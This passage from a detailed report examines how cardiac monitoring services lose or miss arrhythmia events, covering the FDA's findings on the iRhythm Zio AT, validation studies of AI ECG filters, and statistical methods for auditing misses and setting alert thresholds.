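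The FDA's published documents do not give the number of patients who wore the patch or reached the limit, so the 28 complaints cannot be turned into a rate. Complaints also depend on someone noticing that an event in the final report should have produced an earlier alert. By June 2023, MedTech Dive had counted 46 incident reports about the Zio AT in the FDA's database, 31 of them published since the start of 2022, but noted that rising sales could explain the increase.

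iRhythm replied that the limit was a design limitation and not a nonconformance, meaning a failure to meet the product's requirements, and that it would not add a visual signal. The FDA answered that the design assumed patches would reach the limit only in rare cases. The complaints showed that they reached it more often than expected, which made it a nonconformance. iRhythm also said that it contacted clinics when a patch neared the limit and offered a replacement. The agency considered this inadequate because doctors need to understand the limit before a patch reaches it.

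The FDA and iRhythm also disagreed about which patients the device was for. The FDA had cleared it for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, while iRhythm's marketing described near-real-time monitoring of high-risk patients. A limit that only delays diagnosis in patients who do not need real-time monitoring can remove the main safeguard for high-risk patients.

### Recordings that nobody could open

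iRhythm also held back recordings for an administrative reason. If a clinic activated a patch before completing the patient's registration, the patch recorded and transmitted as usual, but iRhythm's technicians could not open the data. According to the FDA, the company had known of this since at least 2017. The inspection confirmed 39 examples, and the unread recordings included significant arrhythmias that required a call to the physician.

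The FDA investigators found that some of these registrations already identified the patient and lacked only billing or insurance details. In some of the affected cases, doctors had asked to be notified immediately of life-threatening arrhythmias. The records did not show that iRhythm had followed up to find out whether the delay harmed anyone.

iRhythm replied that testing facilities need the registration details to meet requirements related to billing Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The FDA answered that this did not address the problem, since a recording that nobody can analyse cannot serve its purpose. A service can avoid this failure by separating the two tasks: staff need to know whose heart it is and whom to call before they can act on a recording, but they do not need an insurance number.

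### How false alerts use up a quota

The limit of 500 automatic transmissions covers all arrhythmias together. For each type, the patch sends up to four strips an hour, or 96 a day. If a loose electrode made the patch report false pauses at that rate, they would use up all 500 transmissions in a little over five days. If the woman in the earlier example then had her twenty seconds of VT on day eight, the patch could detect and record it correctly but would not send it. At half that rate of false pauses, the patch would reach the limit on day eleven, before the end of a 14-day test.

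A false alert about one arrhythmia can therefore cause a service to miss a different one several days later. Correct alerts also count toward the quota. Patients with frequent arrhythmias are likely to reach the limit first, so automatic alerts may stop for some of the people who most need them. iRhythm reduces one source of alerts by no longer transmitting AF episodes with a heart rate between 40 and 180 once the patch has documented AF.

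The problem has to be solved before the patch transmits a strip, for instance through better skin contact or a stricter detection rule on the patch. Filtering on the company's server comes too late, because the transmission has already counted against the quota. A manufacturer could also reserve part of the quota for VT, long pauses and complete heart block.

Button presses have a separate quota, so patients can still press the button after the patch has reached its automatic limit, unless they are asleep or unconscious.

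The FDA investigators also found that iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned gateways without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data. In its own investigation, the company noted that the old data could use up the new patient's transmission quota. iRhythm later determined that heartbeat data from an earlier patient would not remain on the board. It also switched to new boards until it had a way to verify erasure, and the FDA judged that the response appeared adequate.

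### What changed after the warning letter

In September 2022, before the warning letter, iRhythm began a voluntary recall that covered the limit and the registration delay. It updated the instructions and left the patches in use. A copy of the FDA's entry, RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022), still listed the recall as open in April 2026.

The FDA cleared two sets of changes to the device in October 2024. The first, cleared on 21 October, consisted of changes iRhythm had already made without a new application (iRhythm, 2024), including a move from the 2G mobile network to LTE (FDA, 2024). The second, cleared on 30 October, consisted of new design features and labelling meant to address the warning letter. iRhythm said these would reach customers in 2025 (iRhythm, 2024). Neither application included clinical testing, and the FDA summary of the second does not mention the transmission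 limit.

According to the manuals, the limit is still 100 and 500, but it now appears among the warnings. When a patch reaches the limit, it flashes orange three times in three seconds, stops for five seconds and repeats. The clinic gets a notice in iRhythm's online portal and in the daily report. As a patch nears the limit, iRhythm contacts both the doctor's office and the patient and sends another device.

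The loss is now easier to notice but can still happen. iRhythm acknowledges in the instructions for its analysis software that unless someone replaces the patch promptly, it will capture events for a period without transmitting them. The light alone is a weak safeguard because it is on the patient's chest, often under clothing, and it also flashes orange in two other patterns, one for poor skin contact and one for a patch that has stopped recording.

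The current manual is less clear about whether late registration delays notifications. It still warns that they will be delayed if a clinic activates the device before registration, but elsewhere states that the monitoring centre processes and reports actionable arrhythmias while iRhythm contacts the clinic for the missing details. If that happens reliably, missing details no longer delay reports of the most serious events, but a clinic should get written confirmation of this. A July 2026 copy of iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* repeats both the transmission limit and the warning about delays.

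The Zio AT remains on sale, and iRhythm told investors that unit sales grew by more than 50% in 2025, MarketBeat reported. The company plans to launch a successor, the Zio MCT, in the first half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *iRhythm Technologies Touts Medicare Win*. Before buying it, clinics should ask how many events it can send and what happens to events beyond that limit.

### Losses between the heart and the server

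Poor electrode contact can destroy the evidence of an event, whereas a transmission limit delays the report. If the patch lifts from the skin, it records noise or nothing, and no later review can recover the rhythm. Heavy sweating and water can loosen the adhesive. The Zio AT flashes slowly when contact is poor and quickly when it is not recording, so this warning also depends on the patient seeing a light. The FDA investigators also found that iRhythm had not classed reports of detached electrodes in its customer database as complaints. A monitoring service that treats such reports as routine equipment faults may not realise how much signal it has lost.

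Disconnected transmitters usually cause delays instead of permanent losses. iRhythm instructs patients to keep the gateway within ten feet of the patch and in an area with good mobile reception. Baby monitors and wireless routers can interrupt the connection, and the gateway has no mobile service outside the United States. If a patient forgets to turn off airplane mode, the gateway shows a white light at once but its orange error signal appears only after 12 hours.

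Suppose the woman with VT at three in the morning had left her gateway in the kitchen, out of range. The patch would store the event and send it when she came down for breakfast three hours later. At the time of the inspection, iRhythm's system automatically created tickets after a gateway had been silent for 4 or 24 hours, so this gap would not have produced one. ICMs have a similar weakness because they depend on a bedside transmitter or a phone, which the patient may unplug, replace or leave at home.

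An implant can also lose an event when new episodes overwrite old ones. Ten one-minute episodes a day would fill the BIOMONITOR III's 60-minute memory in six days. The device is also limited to sending six strips a day, so it may not send every episode on a day with many, even if the transmitter is working. As with the Zio AT's quota, false detections take up space that may be needed for a real arrhythmia.

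Detection settings can prevent the device from reporting an event. A clinic might switch off AF detection on an ICM because the patient has known AF and the alerts add no useful information. If the patient later has a procedure to treat the AF and nobody switches detection back on, the absence of alerts will make the procedure look successful.

Fixed detection rules have similar gaps. The Zio AT automatically sends VT that lasts 30 seconds at 120 beats a minute, or ten seconds at 150. Twenty seconds of VT at 130 meets neither rule, although Johnson and colleagues would class it as critical. A pause of 3.7 seconds also meets their definition of a critical event but is usually too short for the patch's four-second rule. Both events would appear only in the final report unless the patient pressed the button.

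### Arrhythmias outside the monitored period

A device cannot report an arrhythmia that occurs after the patient stops wearing it. *New Data Presented at HRS 2026* (iRhythm, 2026) describes a retrospective analysis of 11,051 patients who wore one of the company's patches within a year of ablation, a procedure that scars heart tissue to stop AF. AF returned in 21% of them during monitoring. The company reports that 26% "of patients overall" had their first recurrence after 48 hours, but this must mean 26% of those with a recurrence, since only 21% of patients had one. That is about 600 people, or one in 18 of everyone monitored.

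A two-day test would have missed those recurrences. The comparison is fair in that it uses the first two days and the full length of the same recordings. But the announcement comes from a company that sells 14-day patches, and the analysis cannot include recurrences after day 14. It also covers only patients who wore a patch, which doctors may have ordered because they already suspected that AF had returned.

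In the M-KEEPS study, University of Rochester researchers enrolled 350 adults with unexplained palpitations, dizziness or lightheadedness. Each participant received the monitor their physician had ordered, either a 24- or 48-hour Holter or a longer-term patch. They also received a KardiaMobile 6L, a handheld ECG device, to use for 30 days whenever they felt symptoms. The results below come from an announcement by the device's maker, AliveCor (2026).

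| Arrhythmia | Standard monitor only | Handheld device only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 0 | 23 | 6 |
| Atrial flutter (a fast, regular atrial rhythm) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SVT | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Short runs of VT | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Frequent premature ventricular beats | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fast normal rhythm, above 130 beats a minute | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pause | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All patients with an arrhythmia | 13 | 39 | 14 |

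Thirty-nine patients had an arrhythmia that only the handheld device caught, and 13 had one that only the standard monitor caught. (The table gives 53 patients in total for the handheld device, while the text of the announcement gives 52.)

AliveCor concludes that its device outperforms standard monitoring, but the monitoring times were very unequal. A patient with a 48-hour Holter had 28 more days of monitoring with only the handheld device. Even a perfect Holter would have missed AF on day 20 because the test was over. AliveCor also reports an exploratory comparison in 93 patients who wore a patch for at least seven days, in which the patch found arrhythmias in 9 and the handheld device in 22. The monitoring times were closer in this comparison but still unequal, since a patch typically lasts no more than 14 days. To compare the devices themselves, the researchers would need to count only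 arrhythmias that occurred while both were in use.

The 39 patients are still good evidence that short tests miss many arrhythmias in people with symptoms. The 13 patients show a weakness of handheld devices, which record only when the patient starts them and so can miss an arrhythmia that causes no symptoms or makes the patient faint. The single pause in the study appeared only on a standard monitor. Handheld monitoring also adds to the number of recordings that must be read, as the patients made 6,251 in all.

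### A checklist for finding lost events

With a continuous recorder, staff can look for delivery failures when the final report arrives. They list each arrhythmia that should have led to a notification during the test, then check whether the notification came and how long it took. Staff cannot make this comparison with ICMs because the devices never store the full signal.

On the day they fit the patch, staff can also test the connection by asking the patient to press the button and confirming that the strip reaches the clinic's account. This tests the registration and both wireless links, but not the automatic detection or its quota. The other signals below need regular checks, preferably by software that alerts staff when an expected message does not arrive.

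| Stage | How the service loses an event | Signal that reveals the loss | Can staff recover the event later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The device sends data that nobody can open | An active device without a complete registration | Yes, after someone opens the data |
| Electrode contact | The device records noise or nothing | Fewer readable hours per day, or a "leads off" message | No |
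| Detection settings | The device ignores a type, rate or duration of arrhythmia | Settings that differ from the doctor's order, or symptoms without any recorded episode | Only from a continuous recording |
| Device memory | New episodes overwrite old ones | A device counter that shows more episodes than the server has received | No |
| Link from device to transmitter | The transmitter is out of range or unplugged | Hours since the device last made contact | Usually, if the device still holds the recording |
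| Link from transmitter to server | The transmitter has no mobile service or is in airplane mode | Hours since the last message, or several old events arriving together | Usually, after the connection returns |
| Transmission limit | The device stops sending events | A running count close to the limit, or sudden silence after many alerts | Yes, from the final report of a continuous recorder |
| Monitoring centre | A strip waits in the queue | The age of the oldest unread strip | Yes, but late |
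| Delivery to the clinic | The report goes to the wrong account or an unattended inbox | A report that nobody has opened | Yes, but late |
| End of monitoring | The arrhythmia occurs after the device stops recording | Symptoms after the last recorded day, or fewer days of signal than the doctor ordered | No, but the doctor can order another test |

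## Measuring how many dangerous events are missed

When software classifies an arrhythmia as normal, the service files the recording as clear, and the patient's doctor has no reason to ask for it again. Nothing then alerts staff to the error, whereas they can still find a strip that arrived late or went to the wrong inbox and work out what went wrong. Staff can count false alarms by reading the alerts, but to count misses, someone has to read the recordings that the software marked as normal. The service bought the software to avoid that reading.

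Researchers who check mainly the positive results will overestimate sensitivity, because they have hardly looked for false negatives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 people, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if cancer is equally common in people with the same scan result who don't have a biopsy, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group. The scan then finds only 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

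A few cases can change the corrected figure substantially. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one cancer it would be 87%. Good monitoring software should miss very few events, so estimates of its sensitivity will often be this unstable. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) refines a family of corrections that assume only the test result influenced who got checked. Any correction also requires that some negative results were checked.

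### A second recording of the same hours

The most direct way to find missed events is to record the heart with a second device and have experts read that whole recording. Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025), in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, did this for Assert-IQ, an ICM made by Abbott. They analysed recordings from 135 patients who wore a Holter recorder for an average of six days, about a month after receiving the implant. Without knowing what the ICM had detected, a laboratory marked the start and end of every arrhythmia on the Holter recording. The researchers then aligned the two recordings beat by beat.

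The ICM found AF in all 39 patients whose Holter recordings showed AF lasting at least two minutes, and it detected 99.4% of their 522 episodes. It also reported AF in 16 of the 96 patients who had none. An AI filter applied afterwards to the ICM's 1,256 AF detections kept all 1,004 true ones and removed 183 of the 252 false ones.

A Holter records whether or not the implant reacts, so this design can find events the implant never flagged. It cannot test the implant's detection during hours when the Holter recording was unreadable, and the researchers excluded those hours. They also excluded atrial tachycardia and atrial flutter, and did not test VT or pauses.

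The patients were also easy to diagnose. All had known AF that drugs had failed to control, and the 39 with AF on the Holter spent 3,940 hours in it, an average of about 100 hours each, so the implant had many chances to detect AF in every one of them. The formula for sensitivity does not depend on how common AF is, and Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues argue that the sensitivity would therefore hold in other groups. But a stroke patient whose only AF in a month lasts four minutes would be harder to diagnose. Five of the authors work for Abbott, and most of the others consult for the company.

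Rare arrhythmias are the main obstacle to this design. Piorkowski, Busch and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical evaluation of a small implantable cardiac monitor*, compared Biotronik's BioMonitor 2 with a 48-hour Holter in 82 patients. The implant detected every asystole, but only three occurred, in two patients. At that rate, researchers would need about 2,700 patients to collect 100 asystoles.

### Two readers and a panel of cardiologists

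Johnson and colleagues compared two readings of the same signal because they had no second recorder. Their 14,606 patients wore a monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. During routine care, 167 certified technicians had read these recordings with help from an older algorithm. DeepRhythmAI analyzed all the recordings again for the study.

Software then searched the recordings in random order for arrhythmias that the model, the technicians or both had reported, and cut out 34-second strips. Seventeen panels of three experts labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing how the researchers had selected them. If a panel confirmed an arrhythmia that only the model or only the technicians had found anywhere in the patient's recording, the other had missed it.

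| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, technicians | Positive predictive value, model | Positive predictive value, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| VT | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| AF | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| SVT | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Asystole | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

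The model missed 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. The technicians failed to report almost half of the cases of complete heart block. But the model produced more false positives, 12 per 1,000 patient-days to the technicians' 5. That is one false positive for every six two-week recordings, compared with one for every 14.

The gap between the technicians and the model was wider for longer recordings. The technicians were 7.8 times as likely as the model to miss an arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more, although the margins of error overlap. Johnson and colleagues suggest that time pressure and information overload contributed. The technicians' older algorithm probably did too, and the researchers acknowledge that a different one might have changed the results. Their study therefore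 compares DeepRhythmAI with one way of working several years ago, and technicians with better software might miss far fewer arrhythmias.

In the paper's main analysis, the technicians' risk of a miss is 14.1 times the model's. If mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another does not count as a miss, the rates fall to 2.3 per 1,000 patients for the model and 39.4 for the technicians, and the ratio rises to 16.9.

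Johnson and colleagues defend the more lenient count in a commentary on the paper, arguing that a physician would see the arrhythmia under either name. This argument is reasonable for a report at the end of a test, but not for a service that treats VT as more urgent than SVT.

The false-positive rates of 12 and 5 also come from the lenient analysis, which ignores confusion between critical arrhythmias and does not penalise a reader who mistakes second-degree heart block for a critical arrhythmia. The paper's abstract reports these rates beside the stricter count of misses. For a consistent comparison, a buyer can use the lenient analysis's figures for misses, 2.3 and 39.4.

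The study counted an arrhythmia as missed only if the reader overlooked every episode in the recording. If a patient had thirty runs of VT over two weeks and the model found only the one on day 12, the study would record a success. That is fair for a report that arrives after the test, because the patient still gets the diagnosis, but not for telemetry, where the doctor would have lost up to 12 days. The 98.0% sensitivity for VT is therefore the share of recordings with VT in which the model found at least one run, not the chance that it will catch the run a patient is having now.

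According to the study's disclosures, Medicalgorithmics supplied the technology, curated the data, contributed to the statistical analysis and paid consulting fees to Linda Johnson, the principal investigator. Current and former employees wrote the software that selected the strips. The panels also saw the model's heartbeat markers on each strip, though they could move them or add others. The company's product page, *DRAI (DeepRhythmAI)*, nevertheless describes the model's performance as "independently proven" by this study.

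Johnson designed the study before she received any fees, and no company employee sat on the steering committee. The strips were selected at random, and the panels did not know the model's or the technicians' labels. These safeguards make the results more credible, but the company was too involved for the study to be independent.

### Arrhythmias that both readers missed

The panels judged only strips that the researchers had extracted from the recordings. These included some normal rhythm and noise, but 34 seconds is a tiny fraction of a two-week recording. An arrhythmia that both the model and the technicians missed would therefore usually remain unknown.

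Capture–recapture can estimate how many such arrhythmias there were. Ecologists use the method to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) applies it to the situation here, where the same people are given two tests and researchers know the true disease status only of those who test positive.

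The figures in Johnson and colleagues' paper imply roughly 225 confirmed critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients. Both readers found about 177.5 of them, the model alone found 44.3, and the technicians alone found 3.2. The technicians thus found 180.7 in all, of which the model missed 3.2, or 1.8%. If the model missed the same share of the arrhythmias that the technicians overlooked, the number that both missed is

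44.3 × 3.2 ÷ 177.5 = 0.8 per 1,000 patients.

That adds about 0.35% to the known total and lowers the model's sensitivity only slightly, from 98.6% to 98.2%.

The calculation assumes that the two readers err independently, which is unlikely. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that results from two readers who examine the same patients with the same device are likely to be highly correlated. A loose electrode or a very small R-wave makes an arrhythmia harder for both software and people to recognise. The table gives the results assuming that the model also missed 10% or 20% of the arrhythmias that the technicians overlooked.

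| Share of the technicians' misses that the model also missed | Missed by both, per 1,000 patients | Model's sensitivity | Technicians' sensitivity | Technicians' misses for each miss by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (independent errors) | 0.8 | 98.2% | 80.0% | 11 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 96.5% | 78.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 11.1 | 93.9% | 76.5% | 4 |

Johnson and colleagues correctly point out that arrhythmias missed by both readers would not change the finding that the model is more sensitive. In every row, the technicians have about 41 more misses per 1,000 patients than the model. However, the ratio of the technicians' misses to the model's falls from 14 to 4 if both often miss the same signals. The difference in misses is therefore more reliable than either "14 times" or "17 times". To find out which row is closest to the truth, researchers would need to have experts review some complete recordings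 in which neither reader had found anything.

### Expert review of flagged episodes

Makers of ICM filters usually test them on episodes an implant has already flagged. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, tested SmartECG, a filter that runs on Biotronik's remote-monitoring server. It rejected 42.8% of 61,517 ECGs from 368 patients. A board of physicians judged 2,000 episodes, 500 from each of the implant's categories (AF, pause, slow rhythm and fast rhythm), to find out how many real arrhythmias the filter had rejected.

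SmartECG had rejected 15 of the 708 real arrhythmias the board found, or 2.1%. It rejected 5 of 114 episodes of AF, 6 of 279 slow rhythms, 4 of 230 fast rhythms and none of 85 pauses. Bisignani and colleagues adjusted for the mix of episodes in the full collection and estimated a loss of 2.6%. They weighted each category by all its detections, including false ones, but weighting by the estimated number of real arrhythmias gives a similar figure, about 2.5%. A loss of this size would amount to about 545 real episodes in the whole collection, or 1.3 per patient per year.

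Many of these rejections may have done no harm. The 15 episodes came from 15 patients, and in 12 of them SmartECG accepted another episode of the same arrhythmia either earlier or within three days. In another patient, it rejected a slow rhythm but accepted a pause on the same day. The filter evaluated no further episodes of the same type in the remaining two. When an arrhythmia recurs, the filter can therefore miss one episode and still catch another, but it has only one chance if a patient has a single long pause in a year.

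The first two physicians disagreed on 8.6% of the AF episodes, compared with 1.4% of the others. Bisignani and colleagues suggest that some of the five rejected AF episodes were not really AF, so the filter may be better than it appears. It is just as possible that the board dismissed some real AF that the filter also rejected. Biotronik employees co-wrote the paper.

*Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to test Implicity's ILR ECG Analyzer, which works with older Medtronic ICMs. The study included 879 episodes from 546 patients in France and the United States, with at most one episode of each type per patient. A committee of electrophysiologists judged 516 episodes to be abnormal, 283 normal and 80 unreadable. The analyzer kept 509 of the 516 abnormal episodes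 (98.6%) and labelled 215 of the 283 normal ones (76%) as normal.

None of the seven misses was clear-cut, and for each, one committee member had at first judged the rhythm normal. Two were regular fast rhythms that the committee decided were probably atrial tachycardia, and three were very noisy. The remaining two showed a mild form of second-degree heart block and some brief pauses. The filter also labelled six unreadable episodes as normal. A clinic that wants a person to look at every unreadable strip would need to count those as losses too, which lowers the share kept to just under 98%.

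This sensitivity measures whether the filter detected an abnormality, not whether it identified the rhythm correctly, so a VT episode labelled as AF would count as a success. Several of the paper's authors work for Implicity.

Like the validation of Medtronic's filter, both studies leave out arrhythmias that the implant missed. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that they had only signals the ICM had flagged as abnormal. Brochures and business cases should therefore never present a filter's sensitivity as that of the whole monitoring service.

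### Multiplying losses along the chain

To estimate how many events reach the clinic, a service can multiply the sensitivities of successive stages. Piorkowski and colleagues found that the BioMonitor 2 detected 95 of the 98 AF episodes on the Holter, or 96.9%. SmartECG kept 95.6% of the real AF episodes in its test. Together, they would deliver

0.969 × 0.956 = 0.926, or 92.6%.

Of 1,000 AF episodes, the implant would miss 31 and the filter would reject another 43, so 74 would never reach a clinician. A study of the filter alone would reveal only the 43.

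This is an illustration, not the measured performance of a product, because Bisignani and colleagues tested the filter on a later implant, the BioMonitor IIIm, and the two groups of patients differed. The BioMonitor 2 figure also covers only AF lasting at least six minutes. Shorter episodes are harder to detect, so the combined figure for all AF would probably be lower.

Multiplying the implant's sensitivity by the filter's is valid only if the events the implant passes on resemble those in the filter's test. The two stages need not err independently, because the filter's sensitivity is measured only on events that the implant passed on. If a new implant detects more short, noisy episodes of AF than the old one, the filter may reject a larger share of the true episodes it receives, and its published sensitivity would then be too high for the new combination.

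Episodes can also be lost during delivery. If 2% of the remaining episodes were lost because new ones overwrote them or because the device had reached its daily limit, the share delivered would fall from 92.6% to 90.8%, and the clinic would still have to read those episodes. A service that buys each part from a different company has to do this calculation itself, because no single supplier has tested the whole chain.

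### Counting patients, episodes or hours

The same recordings can give quite different sensitivities depending on what the researchers count. Both studies that used a Holter monitor as the reference give all three measures for AF.

| What the researchers counted | Assert-IQ | BioMonitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with AF | 100% of 39 | 100% of 15 |
| Episodes of AF | 99.4% of 522 | 96.9% of 98 |
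| Hours of AF | 93.0% of 3,940 | 93.6% of 401 |

Each measure suits a different question. A doctor who wants to know whether a stroke patient has AF needs the figure for patients. A doctor judging whether treatment has reduced the amount of AF needs the figure for hours of AF, of which Assert-IQ missed about 276. For an arrhythmia that needs a same-day response, such as sustained VT, the figure for episodes matters most, because detecting only the next episode may be too late.

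The number of episodes depends on the counting rule. In the Assert-IQ study, the Holter readers marked 522 episodes of AF, but the ICM made 1,004 correct detections, evidently because it split many long episodes into several shorter ones. A company that counts ICM detections and a hospital that counts Holter episodes will have different denominators for the same patients.

A few patients can also dominate a count of episodes. Suppose ten patients have VT, nine of them once and the tenth 91 times. Software that finds all 91 of the tenth patient's episodes but only four of the other nine has a sensitivity of 95% by episode, but it misses five of the ten patients. Software that finds all nine single episodes but only 11 of the 91 has a sensitivity of 20% by episode and 100% by patient.

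Real misses do cluster in this way. All three AF episodes that the BioMonitor 2 missed came from one patient, whose AF alternated with atrial flutter. Flutter is more regular than AF, and the implant detects AF by its irregularity. If misses were random, the implant would be very unlikely to miss all three of a patient's episodes. When a patient's rhythm or signal causes the misses, the implant can miss every episode that patient has.

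Positive predictive value also depends on how detections are counted. After filtering, 93.6% of all Assert-IQ detections were correct. When Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues calculated the value for each patient and averaged the results, it was 76.5%. Patients with a lot of real AF had contributed most of the correct detections. A statistical model that allows for repeated episodes in the same patient gave 86.1%. A clinic that follows many people without known AF should expect a figure lower than 93.6%, because those patients can contribute only false alarms.

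### Predictive values in another clinic

Predictive values depend on how common an arrhythmia is, so a clinic has to recalculate those for DeepRhythmAI using the prevalence among its own patients. The VT results imply that about 0.7% of patients in the study had VT lasting at least ten seconds. The table applies the published sensitivities and specificities to 10,000 patients at that prevalence and at ten times that prevalence, which a clinic for people with severe heart disease might see.

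| Reader and prevalence of VT | Patients with VT | Missed | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians, 0.7% | 70 | 25 | 99.7% | 69% |
| Technicians, 7% | 700 | 249 | 97.4% | 96% |
| Model, 0.7% | 70 | 1.4 | 99.99% | 28% |
| Model, 7% | 700 | 14 | 99.8% | 80% |

At the higher prevalence, one in 38 of the technicians' reports of no VT is wrong, compared with about one in 400 at the lower prevalence. The model's positive predictive value rises from 28% to 80%, so it was low in the study partly because VT was rare there.

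These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity constant, but both may vary between groups of patients. People with severe heart disease may have longer runs of VT, which are easier to detect, or abnormal QRS complexes, which make VT harder to tell from other rhythms. A clinic can use the table's method for a first estimate but needs some local recordings to check it.

### How many suppressed cases to audit

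A service that cannot review every case its software suppresses can review a random sample. If reviewers find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit for the true rate of misses among suppressed cases. The limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases examined, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects. With no misses in 3,000 suppressed cases, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

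If 1 in 1,000 suppressed cases were wrongly suppressed, each randomly drawn case would have a 99.9% chance of being a correct suppression. The chance of drawing 3,000 correct suppressions in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make a sample with no wrong suppressions even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the service would need about 4,600 cases instead of 3,000.

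A single miss raises the requirement considerably:

| Misses found in the sample | Cases needed for an upper 95% limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The same arithmetic shows how little a perfect score in a small test proves. SmartECG kept all 85 pauses, but it could still be rejecting as many as 3.5% of them. Crespin and colleagues emphasise that their filter did not label any asystole, slow rhythm or VT as normal. Their test contained only ten episodes of VT or ventricular fibrillation, so the true loss for these rhythms could be as high as 26%. (The rule of three is less accurate for very small samples and would give 30%.)

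A limit of 1 in 1,000 may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a proportion of suppressed episodes, not of real arrhythmias. If a service suppresses 100,000 episodes in a year and correctly reports 200 episodes of VT, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 suppressed episodes would mean 100 missed episodes of VT. Its sensitivity would then be 200 out of 300, or 67%. To show that the software keeps at least 95% of VT, the service would have to rule out more than about ten misses among the 100,000. It would need a random sample of well over 20,000 suppressed episodes with no VT among them.

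Few clinics could review that many. They can get more from a smaller audit by sampling heavily where misses are most likely, such as noisy strips and fast rhythms just below a cut-off, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results by the size of each group. Several clinics that use the same version of the software could also pool their audits.

The sample needs to include many patients, since 3,000 strips from 30 people are much weaker evidence than one strip from each of 3,000 people. It also needs to be larger if the reviewers miss some arrhythmias themselves. If they recognise only 80%, as the technicians did in the DeepRhythmAI study, they need to examine 3,750 cases without finding a missed event to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

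## Setting alert thresholds against review workload

When software scores each episode for the probability of a real arrhythmia, the service has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which a person sees the episode. This threshold largely determines how many real events the software suppresses, which an audit can measure. Lowering it reduces misses but increases alerts.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 episodes a day from ICMs, and its software correctly estimates the probability that each shows a serious arrhythmia. The figures are invented.

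| Probability of a serious arrhythmia | Episodes per day | Real events expected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 60 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.3% | 200 | 0.6 |
| 0.05% | 630 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 1% adds 100 alerts a day and finds one more event a day. Lowering it further to 0.3% adds another 200 alerts a day and finds 0.6 more events a day. Reading everything adds another 630 a day and finds one more event every three days. Each step takes more reading per event found, so the service needs a rule for how far to lower the cut-off.

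### When an alert is worth raising

Let p be the probability that an episode is real, C_FP the cost of a needless review and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the service raises an alert, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the review may turn out to be needless. If it raises no alert, its expected loss is p × C_FN. The alert is worth raising when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

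p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. The service in the example should then review the first four rows of the table, which contain 370 alerts a day and 9.6 of the 9.9 real events.

The ratio of 500 needless reviews to one avoided miss is a value judgement, and it is easier to discuss as staff time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 11.3 minutes for each non-actionable alert, taken from a time-and-motion study by Seiler and colleagues. At that rate, a service that chooses this ratio is willing to use about 94 hours of staff time to avoid one miss.

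A single weight for missed events relative to needless reviews may be too low for asystole and far too high for AF in a patient who already takes a blood thinner. If a miss is only as bad as a needless review, the alert threshold rises to a 50% probability that the event is real, and if a miss does no harm, no alert is worth raising. A service therefore needs different thresholds for different arrhythmias and patients.

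Positive predictive value alone does not show whether a threshold is right. With a threshold of 0.2%, the service is right to raise alerts just above it, even though almost all of them will be false. A service can also have a fairly high positive predictive value and still do many reviews that are not worth doing, because the value averages likely and unlikely alerts. If the service in the example read all 1,000 episodes, about 1% would be real, which is five times the threshold, but 630 of the reviews would not be worth doing.

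The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of the episodes that the software scores at 1%, about one in 100 should be real. Many neural networks produce inaccurate probabilities, and a score that is accurate in one clinic can be wrong in another where the arrhythmia is rarer. Very low probabilities are hard to check because reviewers would have to read about 5,000 episodes scored at 0.2% to find ten real events.

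### When staff cannot read every worthwhile alert

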